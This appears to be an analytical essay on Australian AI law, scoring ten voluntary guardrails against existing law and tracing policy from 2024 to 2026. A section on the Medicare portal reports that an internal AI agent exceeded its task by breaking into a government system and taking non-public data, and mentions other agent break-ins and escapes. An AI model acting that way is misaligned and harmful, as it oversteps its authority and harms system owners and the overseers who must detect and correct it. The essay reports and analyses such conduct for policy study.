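The scores are for a hypothetical company that has made no public claim about a standard and signed no contract requiring one. Its turnover is above A$3 million, so the Privacy Act binds it, and its AI system uses personal information. The scores exclude laws for particular settings, such as workplaces, medical devices and lending. They also exclude directors' duties, because those duties protect the company, and a board might reasonably accept a risk that falls mostly on other people.

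| Guardrail | Law that could reach its neglect | Who could act | Must harm come first? | What remains unenforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Privacy Act, on systems for complying with it | OAIC | No: reached before harm | An AI strategy, training and a named owner for matters other than privacy |
| 2. Risk management | Privacy Act, as in Bunnings; negligence | OAIC; an injured person | No: reached before harm | Assessing other risks, until one of them hurts somebody |
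| 3. Security and data quality | Privacy Act, on security and accuracy | OAIC | No: reached before harm | The quality and origin of data that isn't personal |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Negligence, product liability, consumer guarantees | An injured person or a customer; sometimes the ACCC | Yes: reached only after harm | Any missing test that has not yet led to harm |
| 5. Human control | Negligence, product liability | An injured person | Yes: reached only after harm | A missing off switch that nobody has needed yet |
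| 6. Telling people about AI | Privacy Act, on automated decisions; Australian Consumer Law, on misleading silence | OAIC; ACCC | No: reached before harm | Telling a person that AI helped to decide their own case |
| 7. Challenging decisions | No general law; privacy law covers only complaints about privacy and the correction of personal data | OAIC, on those points alone | Not reached | An appeal or a review by a human |
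| 8. Sharing information with other firms | Negligence and product liability, for failing to warn | An injured person | Yes: reached only after harm | Routine sharing of test results and data sources |
| 9. Records | No general law | Nobody | Not reached | The AI register and most other records |
| 10. Consultation and fairness | No general law on consultation; discrimination law covers some unfair results | A person who suffers discrimination, over the result | Not reached | Consulting the people whom a system affects |

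Existing law reaches four of the ten guardrails before harm, three only after harm, and three not at all. Coverage, the share of practices whose neglect some binding law could reach, is seven out of ten. These scores are an interpretation, as neither the government nor a court has classified the guardrails this way, and a lawyer could reasonably classify some of them differently. For instance, Guardrail 10 would count as reached after harm if its main practice were taken to be fairness instead of consultation.

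The scores also reflect what the law allows regulators to do rather than how they usually act. The Privacy Commissioner could sue over weak security before a breach, but the cases against Australian Clinical Labs, Medibank and Optus all followed breaches.

Most of the coverage before harm occurs comes from privacy law. If the AI system uses no personal information, only guardrail 6 stays in the first group, through consumer law. Existing law can then enforce six guardrails only after harm occurs, and it still cannot enforce the other three. The result is much the same for a company too small to be covered by the Privacy Act. The 2024 standard from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives a fictional example in which a retailer, NewCo, installs a chatbot that asks customers for their gender and offers discounts only to men. The standard lists a potential breach of privacy law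 among the consequences. NewCo has a turnover of A$3.5 million. If its turnover were A$2.9 million, the Act would probably not apply to it.

In the other version of the story, NewCo follows the standard. Its head of sales tests the chatbot with a planned discount, finds the bias and keeps the system for internal use. The test prevents the harm, but no general law would have penalised NewCo just for skipping it. Existing law can enforce testing and human control, the two guardrails that most directly affect how an AI system behaves, only after harm has occurred.

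The sceptic is therefore largely right that the law's concerns are limited. Privacy law is an important exception, because it requires a company to organise itself properly as well as forbidding bad results. Since most business AI handles information about people, this requirement covers a good deal of ordinary AI governance. The government's table includes other concerns that the sceptic leaves out, such as copyright, competition and defamation, but none of them would cover guardrails 7, 9 or 10.

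### A lender that treats applicants unfairly

The department gives a bank's algorithm for deciding home loans as its example of a system that significantly affects people. Suppose a lender trains such a model on its past loans and never compares the results for different groups. In one year, 5,000 men and 5,000 women who are equally able to repay apply for loans. The model approves 70% of the men and 62% of the women, partly because it marks people down for gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have had children. At the men's rate, 400 more women would have received a loan.

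The OAIC could act early on part of this. Because the model uses personal information, the lender probably needs a documented assessment of the model's privacy risks. According to the government's table, an output about a person may be new personal information, so the lender may also have to take reasonable steps to make its credit scores accurate. But neither duty clearly requires the lender to compare approval rates for men and women.

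The Sex Discrimination Act applies after the model has rejected women. It prohibits a condition that disadvantages women unless the condition is reasonable. A rejected applicant can complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which tries to settle the dispute but cannot fine the lender. If the dispute isn't settled, she can go to court.

She then has little evidence, because she knows only that the lender refused her. The lender's privacy policy will have to mention the software, but not the approval rates. To support her case, her lawyers would have to obtain the lender's records and run the comparison that the lender never ran. If one in a hundred of the 400 women complains, the lender faces four complaints.

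Existing law can't enforce Guardrail 7 against companies in general, but it requires licensed lenders to do much of what the guardrail recommends. A company that offers home loans to consumers needs a credit licence, which obliges it to act "efficiently, honestly and fairly", run a complaints procedure and belong to an outside complaints scheme. ASIC can enforce these duties without waiting for a borrower to sue.

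If the model marks people down for living in certain suburbs, without disadvantaging any group that discrimination law protects, the Human Rights Commission would have no grounds to act. ASIC could perhaps argue that the practice was unfair, but that would be a harder case. The standard defines unfairness more broadly, as unjustified treatment that favours some groups over others, whether or not the law protects those groups. As the sceptic predicts, a lender that tested only for what it could be sued over would look at sex and race and ignore suburbs.

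Consultation might have revealed either problem sooner. In another of the department's fictional examples, a retailer called EcoRetail considers a facial recognition system with a stated accuracy of 99%. About 300 people visit its stores each day, so the system could misidentify three of them. When EcoRetail consults its staff, they ask whether the accuracy is the same for everyone and learn that it falls to 95% for some racial groups, so the company abandons the plan. Work safety law requires employers to consult staff about safety risks, but no general law requires a company to consult its customers about AI.

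### A developer that skips dangerous-capability tests

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks developers of general-purpose models to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with hacking or biological weapons, and to have the testing methods and results independently reviewed. The reviewers may come from inside or outside the company.

Suppose an Australian developer releases a general-purpose model without testing whether it could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The developer has never claimed to run such tests, no customer has asked for them, and nobody has misused the model.

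The OAIC could ask how the developer protects its users' conversations, but it doesn't regulate pathogen risks. The ACCC could argue that customers assume such a test has taken place, but it would need evidence, and many customers have probably never thought about it. Nobody can sue for negligence, because nobody has been hurt. ASIC might ask whether the directors had recklessly exposed the company to risk, but that would protect shareholders better than the public.

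Product safety law looks more promising, because the government can ban or recall consumer goods that "will or may cause injury". But it is uncertain how well that power applies to a model that customers use over the internet. The government would also need some reason to think the model is dangerous, and the developer has avoided producing the best evidence.

In the lender's case, the law could at least act once the harm had occurred. For a catastrophe, that may be too late, and the threat of legal action may not deter the developer beforehand. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing A$500 billion of harm, and its developer is worth A$10 billion. The expected harm is A$500 million. But the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only A$10 million. If a A$50 million testing programme would remove the danger, the public should want it, but the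 developer would expect to save money by skipping it.

Victims of smaller harms may decide not to sue. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) covers the attack that OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but said Hugging Face would not take legal action at that time. If the law required the tests, a regulator would not have to decide whether to sue.

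US experience suggests that the gap isn't unique to Australia. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing US law may offer no clear way to hold AI companies responsible for such attacks. Even under new state AI laws, developers in California, New York and Illinois have to report only incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion of damage, or that involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risk, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Governments that want information about less severe incidents have to use powers from other laws or sue.

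In a speech on AI safety, the Australian minister Andrew Charlton drew a similar line between ordinary harms, such as an automated decision that nobody can explain, and a "second horizon" of frontier risks. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare data portal, the government announced that it would legislate for the frontier risks. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists independent evaluation of models, security controls throughout development and use, and rapid reporting of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds risk assessments and disclosure of safety frameworks.

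Parliament has not yet passed those duties. They would cover much of guardrails 2, 3 and 4 before harm occurs, but only for frontier AI companies. They would give the lender no new obligation to compare its approval rates.

### Claims and contracts can cover any guardrail

Consumer and contract law can enforce any of the ten guardrails, provided that a company makes a definite claim about the guardrail or agrees to it in a contract. A false claim to consult community groups can be as misleading as a false claim to encrypt data, and a contract can require a supplier to meet tenants' groups every three months. The sceptic treats existing law as a fixed list of concerns, which describes these two legal routes poorly.

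Contracts probably help most with guardrails 4, 5, 8 and 9. A hospital that buys diagnostic software wants the test results, an off switch, warnings about known faults and records it can inspect, because it must deal with the consequences if the software fails. The procurement advice from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources covers guardrails 2 to 10.

That advice includes a process for handling contested outcomes and work on the needs of affected people. But a buyer has less reason to pay for guardrails 7 and 10, which mainly benefit outsiders such as rejected applicants. The government's own contract template has no separate clause on public complaints or consultation. Similarly, a bank could demand dangerous-capability tests before it buys a model, but most of the benefit would go to people who aren't its customers.

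Public claims are even less reliable as a remedy, because a company can stay silent or keep its wording vague. For example, "We engage with stakeholders" sounds like a commitment to guardrail 10, but a company could defend the claim by producing minutes from a single meeting.

### Open-ended duties can grow

Another reply is that existing law can come to cover more concerns. The Privacy Act did not mention facial recognition when the Tribunal found that Bunnings should have written a structured risk assessment for it. A court could similarly decide that reasonable care includes red teaming, or that reasonable steps include an AI register. Guardrail 9 would then be enforceable, at least for systems that use personal information.

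This kind of growth is slow. Bunnings stopped using its system in 2021, and the Tribunal did not rule until 2026. The growth also tends to stay within the purpose of the original law. A privacy tribunal can require increasingly careful handling of personal information, but it has no obvious way to require pathogen tests.

Parliament can extend a duty beyond what existing law requires. On 20 July 2026 the government published five AI consumer safety priorities, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The Attorney-General's Department lists a digital duty of care that would make AI companies build in safety and address potential harm, along with more privacy reform, workplace safety and possible changes to consumer law. Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* contrasts the present Online Safety Act, which relies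 on users' complaints, with the planned duty, which would require companies to assess and reduce risks before harm occurs.

For the services it covers, such a duty could move guardrails 4 and 5 into the first group. That would be a large gain, since these guardrails apply most directly to the AI system. Whether the duty would also require tests for dangerous capabilities depends on whom Parliament decides to protect. A duty owed only to a chatbot's users might not cover strangers whom a user attacks.

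Gadens also expects the privacy reforms to include a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, but that right already exists. It covers only intentional or reckless invasions, so it does little to help people sue a company that was merely careless with its AI.

The government is also considering a new crime. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors could use a voluntary standard as evidence of which steps were reasonable. The offence would still require harmful conduct to have occurred, so the developer in the pathogen example would not have committed it yet.

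If Parliament has to create a duty of care before anyone can enforce guardrail 4 in advance, the sceptic was right about existing law. The Bunnings ruling is a better reply to the sceptic than a new statute, because the Tribunal found the requirement in words that Parliament had already enacted. Neither new legislation nor new interpretation of existing law seems likely to produce a general duty to consult affected communities.

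### The regulators already exist

Defenders of existing law can also point out that regulators can enforce it now. The ACCC, the OAIC and ASIC have investigators, courts that know their statutes and, in some cases, very large penalties. A new AI law needs all of these, and it may arrive late, as in the EU, or never take effect, as in Colorado.

Australia's national AI plan follows this reasoning. Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the AI Safety Institute gives existing regulators independent advice so that AI companies comply with Australian law. In the lender's case, the institute could help an OAIC investigator ask much better questions about how the credit model produces its scores.

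This reply is strongest for guardrails 1, 2, 3 and 6, where a regulator can already act early. It has some force for guardrails 4, 5 and 8, but only after someone has been hurt, and none for guardrails 7, 9 and 10. A maximum penalty of A$100 million does not deter a company that has broken no law, and an expert adviser cannot give the OAIC authority over biological weapons.

A government can use both existing and new law. It can rely on existing regulators for the lender and create a new one for the developer, which is roughly what Australia now plans to do. The review behind that plan, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, argues that the market rewards companies for building more capable systems quickly, so regulation should create "equally strong incentives for safety". It recommends that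 the government consider compulsory, time-limited reports of AI safety problems, including misaligned behaviour. The voluntary guidance describes reporting near misses only as good practice.

### Do companies follow the penalties?

Given the three replies, guardrails 7 and 10 have the least legal support, and dangerous-capability tests depend largely on a law that Parliament has not passed. Reading the statutes cannot establish whether companies will neglect these practices.

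Companies have reasons besides penalties to follow a standard. Staff may refuse to work on a reckless product, and a lender that consults its customers may find a mistake before it becomes expensive. But good intentions are not enough. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre cites a 2025 survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had adopted the relevant practices.

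The new duty to disclose automated decisions offers a way to test the sceptic's prediction. If companies have fixed budgets and spend them on avoiding penalties, they should improve their privacy policies after 10 December 2026 and spend less time on practices such as AI registers and consultation. But a company cannot describe its automated decisions accurately without knowing which systems make them, and finding out may require it to compile much of an AI register. If registers become more common along with the disclosures, penalties for failing to disclose will have encouraged companies to keep registers, which no general law requires.

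## Australia's reliance on existing law, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, the Australian government published ten voluntary AI guardrails and proposed making them compulsory for high-risk uses. Within fifteen months it dropped that plan and chose to rely on existing law. It turned back towards mandatory rules in July 2026, two months before it learned that an American company's AI agent had broken into a government website.

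The compulsory list differed from the voluntary one only in its last item, as White & Case's *Australia launches new AI guidance* explains. That item would have required companies to demonstrate and certify, through a conformity assessment, that they followed the guardrails, whereas the voluntary item asked them to consult the people their systems affect. The proposals paper left open how to define "high-risk" and what kind of law to use.

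### The case for waiting

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, argued against the plan. In its August 2025 interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, it estimated that AI would probably add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years and warned that economy-wide AI rules could put much of that at risk. It wanted all work on the mandatory guardrails to stop until agencies had finished their "gap analyses", according to Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025).

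In a gap analysis, an agency looks at how people use AI in its field and whether that use makes serious harm more likely. It then checks whether existing law deals with the extra risk. If the law falls short, the agency first tries to amend it or enforce it better. The next choice is a new law that applies regardless of the technology used, and the last is a law specifically about AI.

The Productivity Commission thought the guardrails worked well as voluntary guidance, especially for small firms with no risk procedures of their own. In its final report, it gave three reasons for not making them compulsory.

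The Commission objected that the proposed guardrails ignored what existing law already did. Makers of medical devices, for instance, face similar requirements from the medicines regulator, and a second set would raise their costs without making patients safer. The Human Technology Institute, a research group, suggested as a compromise that agencies do a quick gap analysis while the government continued drafting the guardrails. The Commission replied that the drafters would then lack the results they needed.

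The proposal would also have treated every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could have included everyday tools such as ChatGPT. The objection that this was too broad is a fair criticism of the drafting but a weaker one of the principle, because a model that helps one person write emails may help another break into a computer.

The Commission's last objection was that the guardrails regulate processes, not outcomes, so they do not directly prevent harm. A company with a lenient pass mark for its hiring tool could comply and still discriminate. But regulating only outcomes means acting after harm has occurred, which is a poor approach to rare and very large harms. The Commission accepted an exception to outcome-based regulation for cars, which must meet detailed design rules before anyone can import them.

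Business groups and large companies, including Amazon and National Australia Bank, mostly favoured waiting. Unions, child-safety charities and several AI researchers disagreed, many arguing that AI was moving too fast for a pause. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* also argued that delay could expose people to significant harm. The Law Council of Australia's *Harnessing data and digital technology* supported the gap analyses, although the Commission records that the council had reservations about halting the guardrails in the meantime.

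ADM+S, a research centre on automated decisions, argued that an overarching AI law would help existing laws to work, because AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that those laws are extremely hard to apply to them. The Commission agreed that AI can make it difficult to establish who is liable, but thought the problems varied too much from case to case for one set of guardrails to solve them.

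Both sides could argue that their approach would give businesses more certainty. The Commission said that even the threat of regulation can hold back investment, and cited an industry association that described a "wait-and-see" effect. But MYOB, an accounting software company, had mainly asked the government to clarify whether the guardrails were still coming. Pausing the proposal without withdrawing it would have left that unclear.

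### The National AI Plan

The government largely sided with the Commission before the final report was public. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on Australia's "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks" and on voluntary guidance. The Commission's report, which welcomed the plan, is dated 10 December but was released on 19 December, according to *Harnessing data and digital technology* (Dawson and Amir, 2026).

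The plan relied on existing law, but by then agencies had finished only some of the analyses of gaps in that law. The Commission knew of three, which covered health care; medicines and medical devices; and consumer law. The medicines regulator found its legislation largely appropriate, while the Treasury thought the consumer law's definition of "manufacturer" might need amending to fit AI supply chains. None covered computer crime or the developers of frontier models.

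The Commission had also looked abroad and found no consensus. Among the OECD's 38 members, countries with broad AI laws, plus Colorado, produced about 35% of the group's GDP. Jurisdictions with narrow laws produced 16%, and those with no AI laws produced 49%. Colorado has since repealed its law, so the share with broad laws is now a little lower.

### Sixty-four experts on five threats

In September 2025, a month after the interim report, a group of researchers published what amounted to a gap analysis for national security. They summarised it in The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). Borrowing the method of the British government's national risk assessment, they asked 64 experts in AI and governance about five threats:

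- AI agents that people rely on but that are incompetent or make things up;
- agents that exceed their authority or pursue goals their users did not set;
- people who strip the safety measures from downloadable models;
- models that make it easier to hack computers or build weapons of mass destruction;
- a developer losing control of its own model.

The experts estimated how likely each threat was in the next five years to cause at least "moderate" harm, meaning more than nine deaths or more than A$20 million in economic cost. They then estimated how bad the harm would be if it happened.

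They ranked access to dangerous capabilities as the top priority and gave it a 40–50% chance. If it happened, they expected it to cause 201 to 1,000 deaths, or A$2 billion to A$20 billion of damage, a year in Australia. They gave loss of control a 10–20% chance, or roughly 2–4% a year if the risk is constant. Depending on the threat, 78% to 93% of them called the government's current measures inadequate.

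If all 64 experts answered every question, those percentages mean that about 50 to 60 people thought the measures inadequate. That is a large majority, but the experts were not a random sample, and people who study AI risk for a living may be more worried than other specialists. An AI researcher may also know little about Australian negligence law. Some of the forecasts concern events that have never happened, so there is no track record to check them against. The threshold of A$20 million is low for a national disaster. The researchers were also campaigning for rules on AI developers.

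The survey is more useful for showing which regulators are responsible for which risks than for its probability estimates. It acknowledged that existing regulators had most AI risks under control. The medicines regulator could deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft, but it said no regulator was responsible for the risks of general-purpose models. That claim doesn't depend on a forecast, and it was tested within a year.

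### The turn of July 2026

On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI and a new Office of AI within his department to coordinate them. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes this as a reversal of the voluntary approach, and Baker McKenzie calls it a shift away from the December plan.

The change was real, but at first it had little to do with the guardrails. *AI in Australia's interests*, the Prime Minister's media release for the announcement, is most specific about large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their power use when the grid needed it and save water. The government also promised artists control over the use of their work in AI training. It said it aimed to share the benefits of AI and protect national interests, and it spoke of a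 "social licence", meaning public acceptance of the industry.

State and territory leaders discussed the plan on 26 August. That day's communiqué, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026), describes the framework as setting minimum requirements for large data centres and conditions on AI training, but does not specify those conditions. Nothing in the framework would have required a developer to test a model or report an accident, so a company could have met every published requirement on power and water while its agent was breaking into a government website.

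### The Medicare portal

One already had. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was working on a request to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that the agency Services Australia runs, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from documents that the government later tabled in parliament:

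| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date, after a review of past training and evaluation runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email in a daily check | 84 |
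| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, other personal information or passwords. Albanese described the direct consequences as minor. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident".

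For the first 54 days of the delay, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. A reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened this period, because such deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident. To shorten it, the law would have to require better monitoring. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew and was still investigating. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the warning forward by 26 days, to 15 August.

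The government was also slow. After the email arrived, the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), which led the government's rapid review, called both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures, designed and tested for malicious attacks, did not suit this kind of incident.

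### Why no existing duty produced a prompt warning

Several Australian laws deal with hacking and stolen data, but each either placed its duty on someone other than OpenAI or didn't clearly fit what had happened.

| Existing law | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Why it brought no early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act, breach notification | The organisation that holds the personal information | A breach of personal information that is likely to cause serious harm | OpenAI found no sign that personal information was involved, and Services Australia did not know of the breach |
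| Criminal Code, computer offences | Anyone | Intentional unauthorised access or modification | Intent is hard to prove, and the offences punish access without requiring a report |
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Those responsible for critical infrastructure | A cyber incident that affects their own asset | It looks to the operator of the damaged system, not the developer whose software caused the damage |

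Breach notification exists mainly to warn people whose information has leaked. The law firm Sparke Helmore notes that an organisation must promptly assess whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that a notifiable breach has occurred. If the agent had copied the records of 1,000 patients, Services Australia would probably have had to notify them. But it could not have started until it knew about the breach, and it learned of the breach from OpenAI, which had no clear duty to tell anyone.

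The same Act requires holders of personal information to secure the information they hold, but this duty does not require the developer of an AI agent to keep the agent out of other people's systems.

The criminal law covers intrusions, but prosecutors must prove that a person intended the unauthorised access or modification, according to Sparke Helmore's discussion of earlier break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. Intent could be difficult to prove when a model acts on its own or outside its instructions. OpenAI had asked its agent to research medical spending, which is lawful. A company could be careless about which systems its agents access without intending any particular intrusion.

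*Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a *Guardian* report that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. Information Age reports that several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution, and that Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. A successful prosecution would not have solved the reporting problem, because someone who may have committed a crime has less reason to report it.

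Critical infrastructure law is also limited in scope. The Strategist pointed out nine months before the incident that the Act covers AI infrastructure only if it serves government or other critical infrastructure. An internal training run does not obviously do either.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's advice to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety problems suggests that no existing law clearly required OpenAI to report them.

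### Would an AI law have worked better?

AI-specific reporting laws elsewhere do not clearly cover such incidents either. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident in California's law, or in the similar laws of New York and Illinois. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but its definition arguably leaves out an intrusion that kills nobody, damages no critical infrastructure or property and infringes no fundamental rights. The European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance.

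New laws share some of the fault. Legislators mostly wrote them with disasters in mind, and the Medicare breach was closer to a near miss. It was useful to other governments and companies as a warning, but a definition based on the number of dead and injured will miss such warnings.

Australia's abandoned proposal might not have done better. None of its ten guardrails would have required a company to tell the government about an incident. The guardrails on risk management, monitoring and records come closest, and they might have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner, but only if the law covered an unreleased model that a foreign company was training for its own purposes. Parliament also might not have passed the guardrails in time for them to apply by June 2026.

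### Six duties and a regulator

On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. Under the plan, as So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists it, AI companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
2. identify and reduce serious risks from their models;
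3. notify the government rapidly of cybersecurity incidents;
4. allow independent assessment of their models;
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
6. respond as standards and rules change with the technology.

Information Age reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach the security and safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The security and safety duties would apply before release, when the Medicare breach occurred, so they could address the 54 days in which nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed it. The duty to report quickly would address the 29 days after that.

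None of this is law yet. The government plans to put the duties in the AI standards bill it intends to introduce in 2027, alongside the rules on data centres. It has not published the penalties, the deadline for reports or a definition of the companies that must comply. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed law, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the *Guardian*'s reporting.

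OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Companies that must report their mistakes quickly may worry that the reports will be used as evidence against them. PM&C therefore recommended exploring protections for those who disclose, modelled on existing rules that limit what the government may do with information from victims of cyberattacks. Protections that are too generous could let companies avoid penalties for recklessness by reporting it.

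Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the *Guardian* that AI companies are too rich for fines to work and that the people who run them should face criminal liability. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people who can test the models.

Australia's leverage over foreign developers is also uncertain. The parliamentary inquiry's early advice was to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, and to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. This condition would bind only companies that want to train there. The review recommended encouraging frontier companies to bring research and training to Australia, partly to increase the government's influence over them. If the government does so, it may be reluctant to punish the companies it is trying to attract.

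### Did existing law fail, or was this never its job?

The incident supports the critics of the 2025 pause in an important respect. The expert survey listed an AI agent exceeding its authority as the second of five threats, and described such risks as nobody's responsibility. The agent then behaved roughly as in that threat, and no existing duty required the developer to report it promptly. But the breach did not confirm the experts' forecasts, since it killed nobody and there is no sign that it cost close to A$20 million.

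The Productivity Commission could reasonably reply that Australia found a gap in its law and is now filling it, as the Commission advised. In its final report, the Commission listed harms for which AI makes liability hard to establish as one of four types of gap, and asked whether the law should treat a model as a person's agent. It had called for urgent gap analyses, and it accepted AI-specific rules where nothing else would work. However, the hacking of a website exposed this gap before any agency identified it.

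A technology-neutral law could have covered part of the problem. Parliament could require anyone who learns that their software has broken into another person's system to tell the system's owner within three days, whether or not the software uses AI. A neutral version of the duty to allow independent assessment of models would be much harder to write, because the risk comes from what a particular kind of model can do.

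Defenders of the voluntary guidance can say that it was never meant for incidents like this one and should not be judged by it. The 2024 standard was written mostly for businesses that use AI, such as a retailer with a chatbot. OpenAI was developing its own agent, which was not on the market, and Services Australia was not its customer.

That defence is weaker for the 2025 guidance, which includes practices for developers, such as testing the most capable models for hacking ability. The Medicare breach happened during training and evaluation, so a developer could cause such a breach while running these tests. More importantly, the National AI Plan relies on existing law and voluntary guidance for AI in general and sets no stricter rules for frontier developers. The incident is therefore good evidence against that policy for frontier developers, but weak evidence about the guidance itself.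 It is almost no evidence about whether privacy and discrimination law can control a lender's credit model.

### Who would still depend on voluntary guidance

The November plan would impose no new general duties on most Australian organisations that use AI. It targets companies that build frontier models, while the July plan targets operators of large data centres. An employer that buys a hiring tool, a lender that trains its own credit model and a hospital that uses software to read scans fall into neither group. Smaller developers of specialised tools are probably outside both groups too, though this depends on how the bill defines an AI company.

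In early 2025, 82% of firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, as had 33% of those with up to four employees, according to government figures cited by the Productivity Commission. The largest firms have lawyers and often already follow procedures similar to those in the voluntary AI standards, but the smallest may have neither, and many have too little turnover for the Privacy Act to apply to them.

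The parliamentary committee's final report, in November 2026, mainly offers small businesses help. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, its more than 40 recommendations include support programmes and awareness campaigns for them. The committee heard that staff often feel management imposes AI on them, and it wants the government to encourage employers to consult workers before introducing new tools. But the recommendations are not law, and encouragement would not oblige employers to consult anyone. The recommendations also do little for people outside the workplace, such as rejected borrowers, who would still be consulted only if the lender were willing.

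## Whether legal pressure changes what firms do

Legal pressure can change a firm's conduct, its paperwork or both. Suppose a regulator tells a lender to take reasonable steps to control its credit model. The lender might compare approval rates for men and women and correct the model. Or it might set up a committee, publish a fairness policy and leave the model alone. Sociologists call the second response symbolic compliance, which means adopting visible signs of compliance without changing conduct.

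A firm can comply symbolically without meaning to deceive anyone, and its managers may sincerely believe that the committee has solved the problem. AI standards are too new to show which response is more common. The best evidence comes from employment and environmental law, where researchers have had decades of records to study.

### How a firm's own procedures become proof of compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964 but did not define it precisely. Edelman described what followed as a sequence:

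1. Employers were unsure what the law required, so they created anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and equal-opportunity offices.
2. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these arrangements to one another until most large employers had them.
3. Judges who had to decide what a responsible employer does looked at what employers were doing, and came to accept the arrangements as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked.

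She called this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations a law regulates help determine what it means. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' procedures more often over time, and were most likely to do so when the person suing had little power. Some of these decisions may still have been right, since a complaint procedure that works is good evidence of a careful employer.

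In 1998 the US Supreme Court made complaint procedures part of a defence against liability for harassment by supervisors. An employer can sometimes avoid liability if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. An employer might therefore benefit from having a procedure that its staff are too afraid to use.

The same could happen with AI. "Reasonable steps" is vague, and firms are now defining it through registers, committees and certificates. A judge might be impressed by these without asking how many women the credit model rejected. The Bunnings ruling only partly fits this pattern. The Tribunal insisted on a structured document, but it also examined how the cameras worked and what they were for.

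Some internal arrangements change results. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and evaluations did the least to raise the share of white women, black women and black men in management. Making specific people responsible for diversity did the most, and also made the training more effective. This is mildly encouraging for Australia's six practices, which start with deciding who is accountable.

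### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

American chemical companies started a scheme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% in a decade. The scheme required members of the industry's main trade association to adopt more than 100 management practices.

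The scheme resembled a modern AI standard. It told companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but not by how much. Each company assessed itself every year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody from outside had to check the assessment. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one board member described its approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

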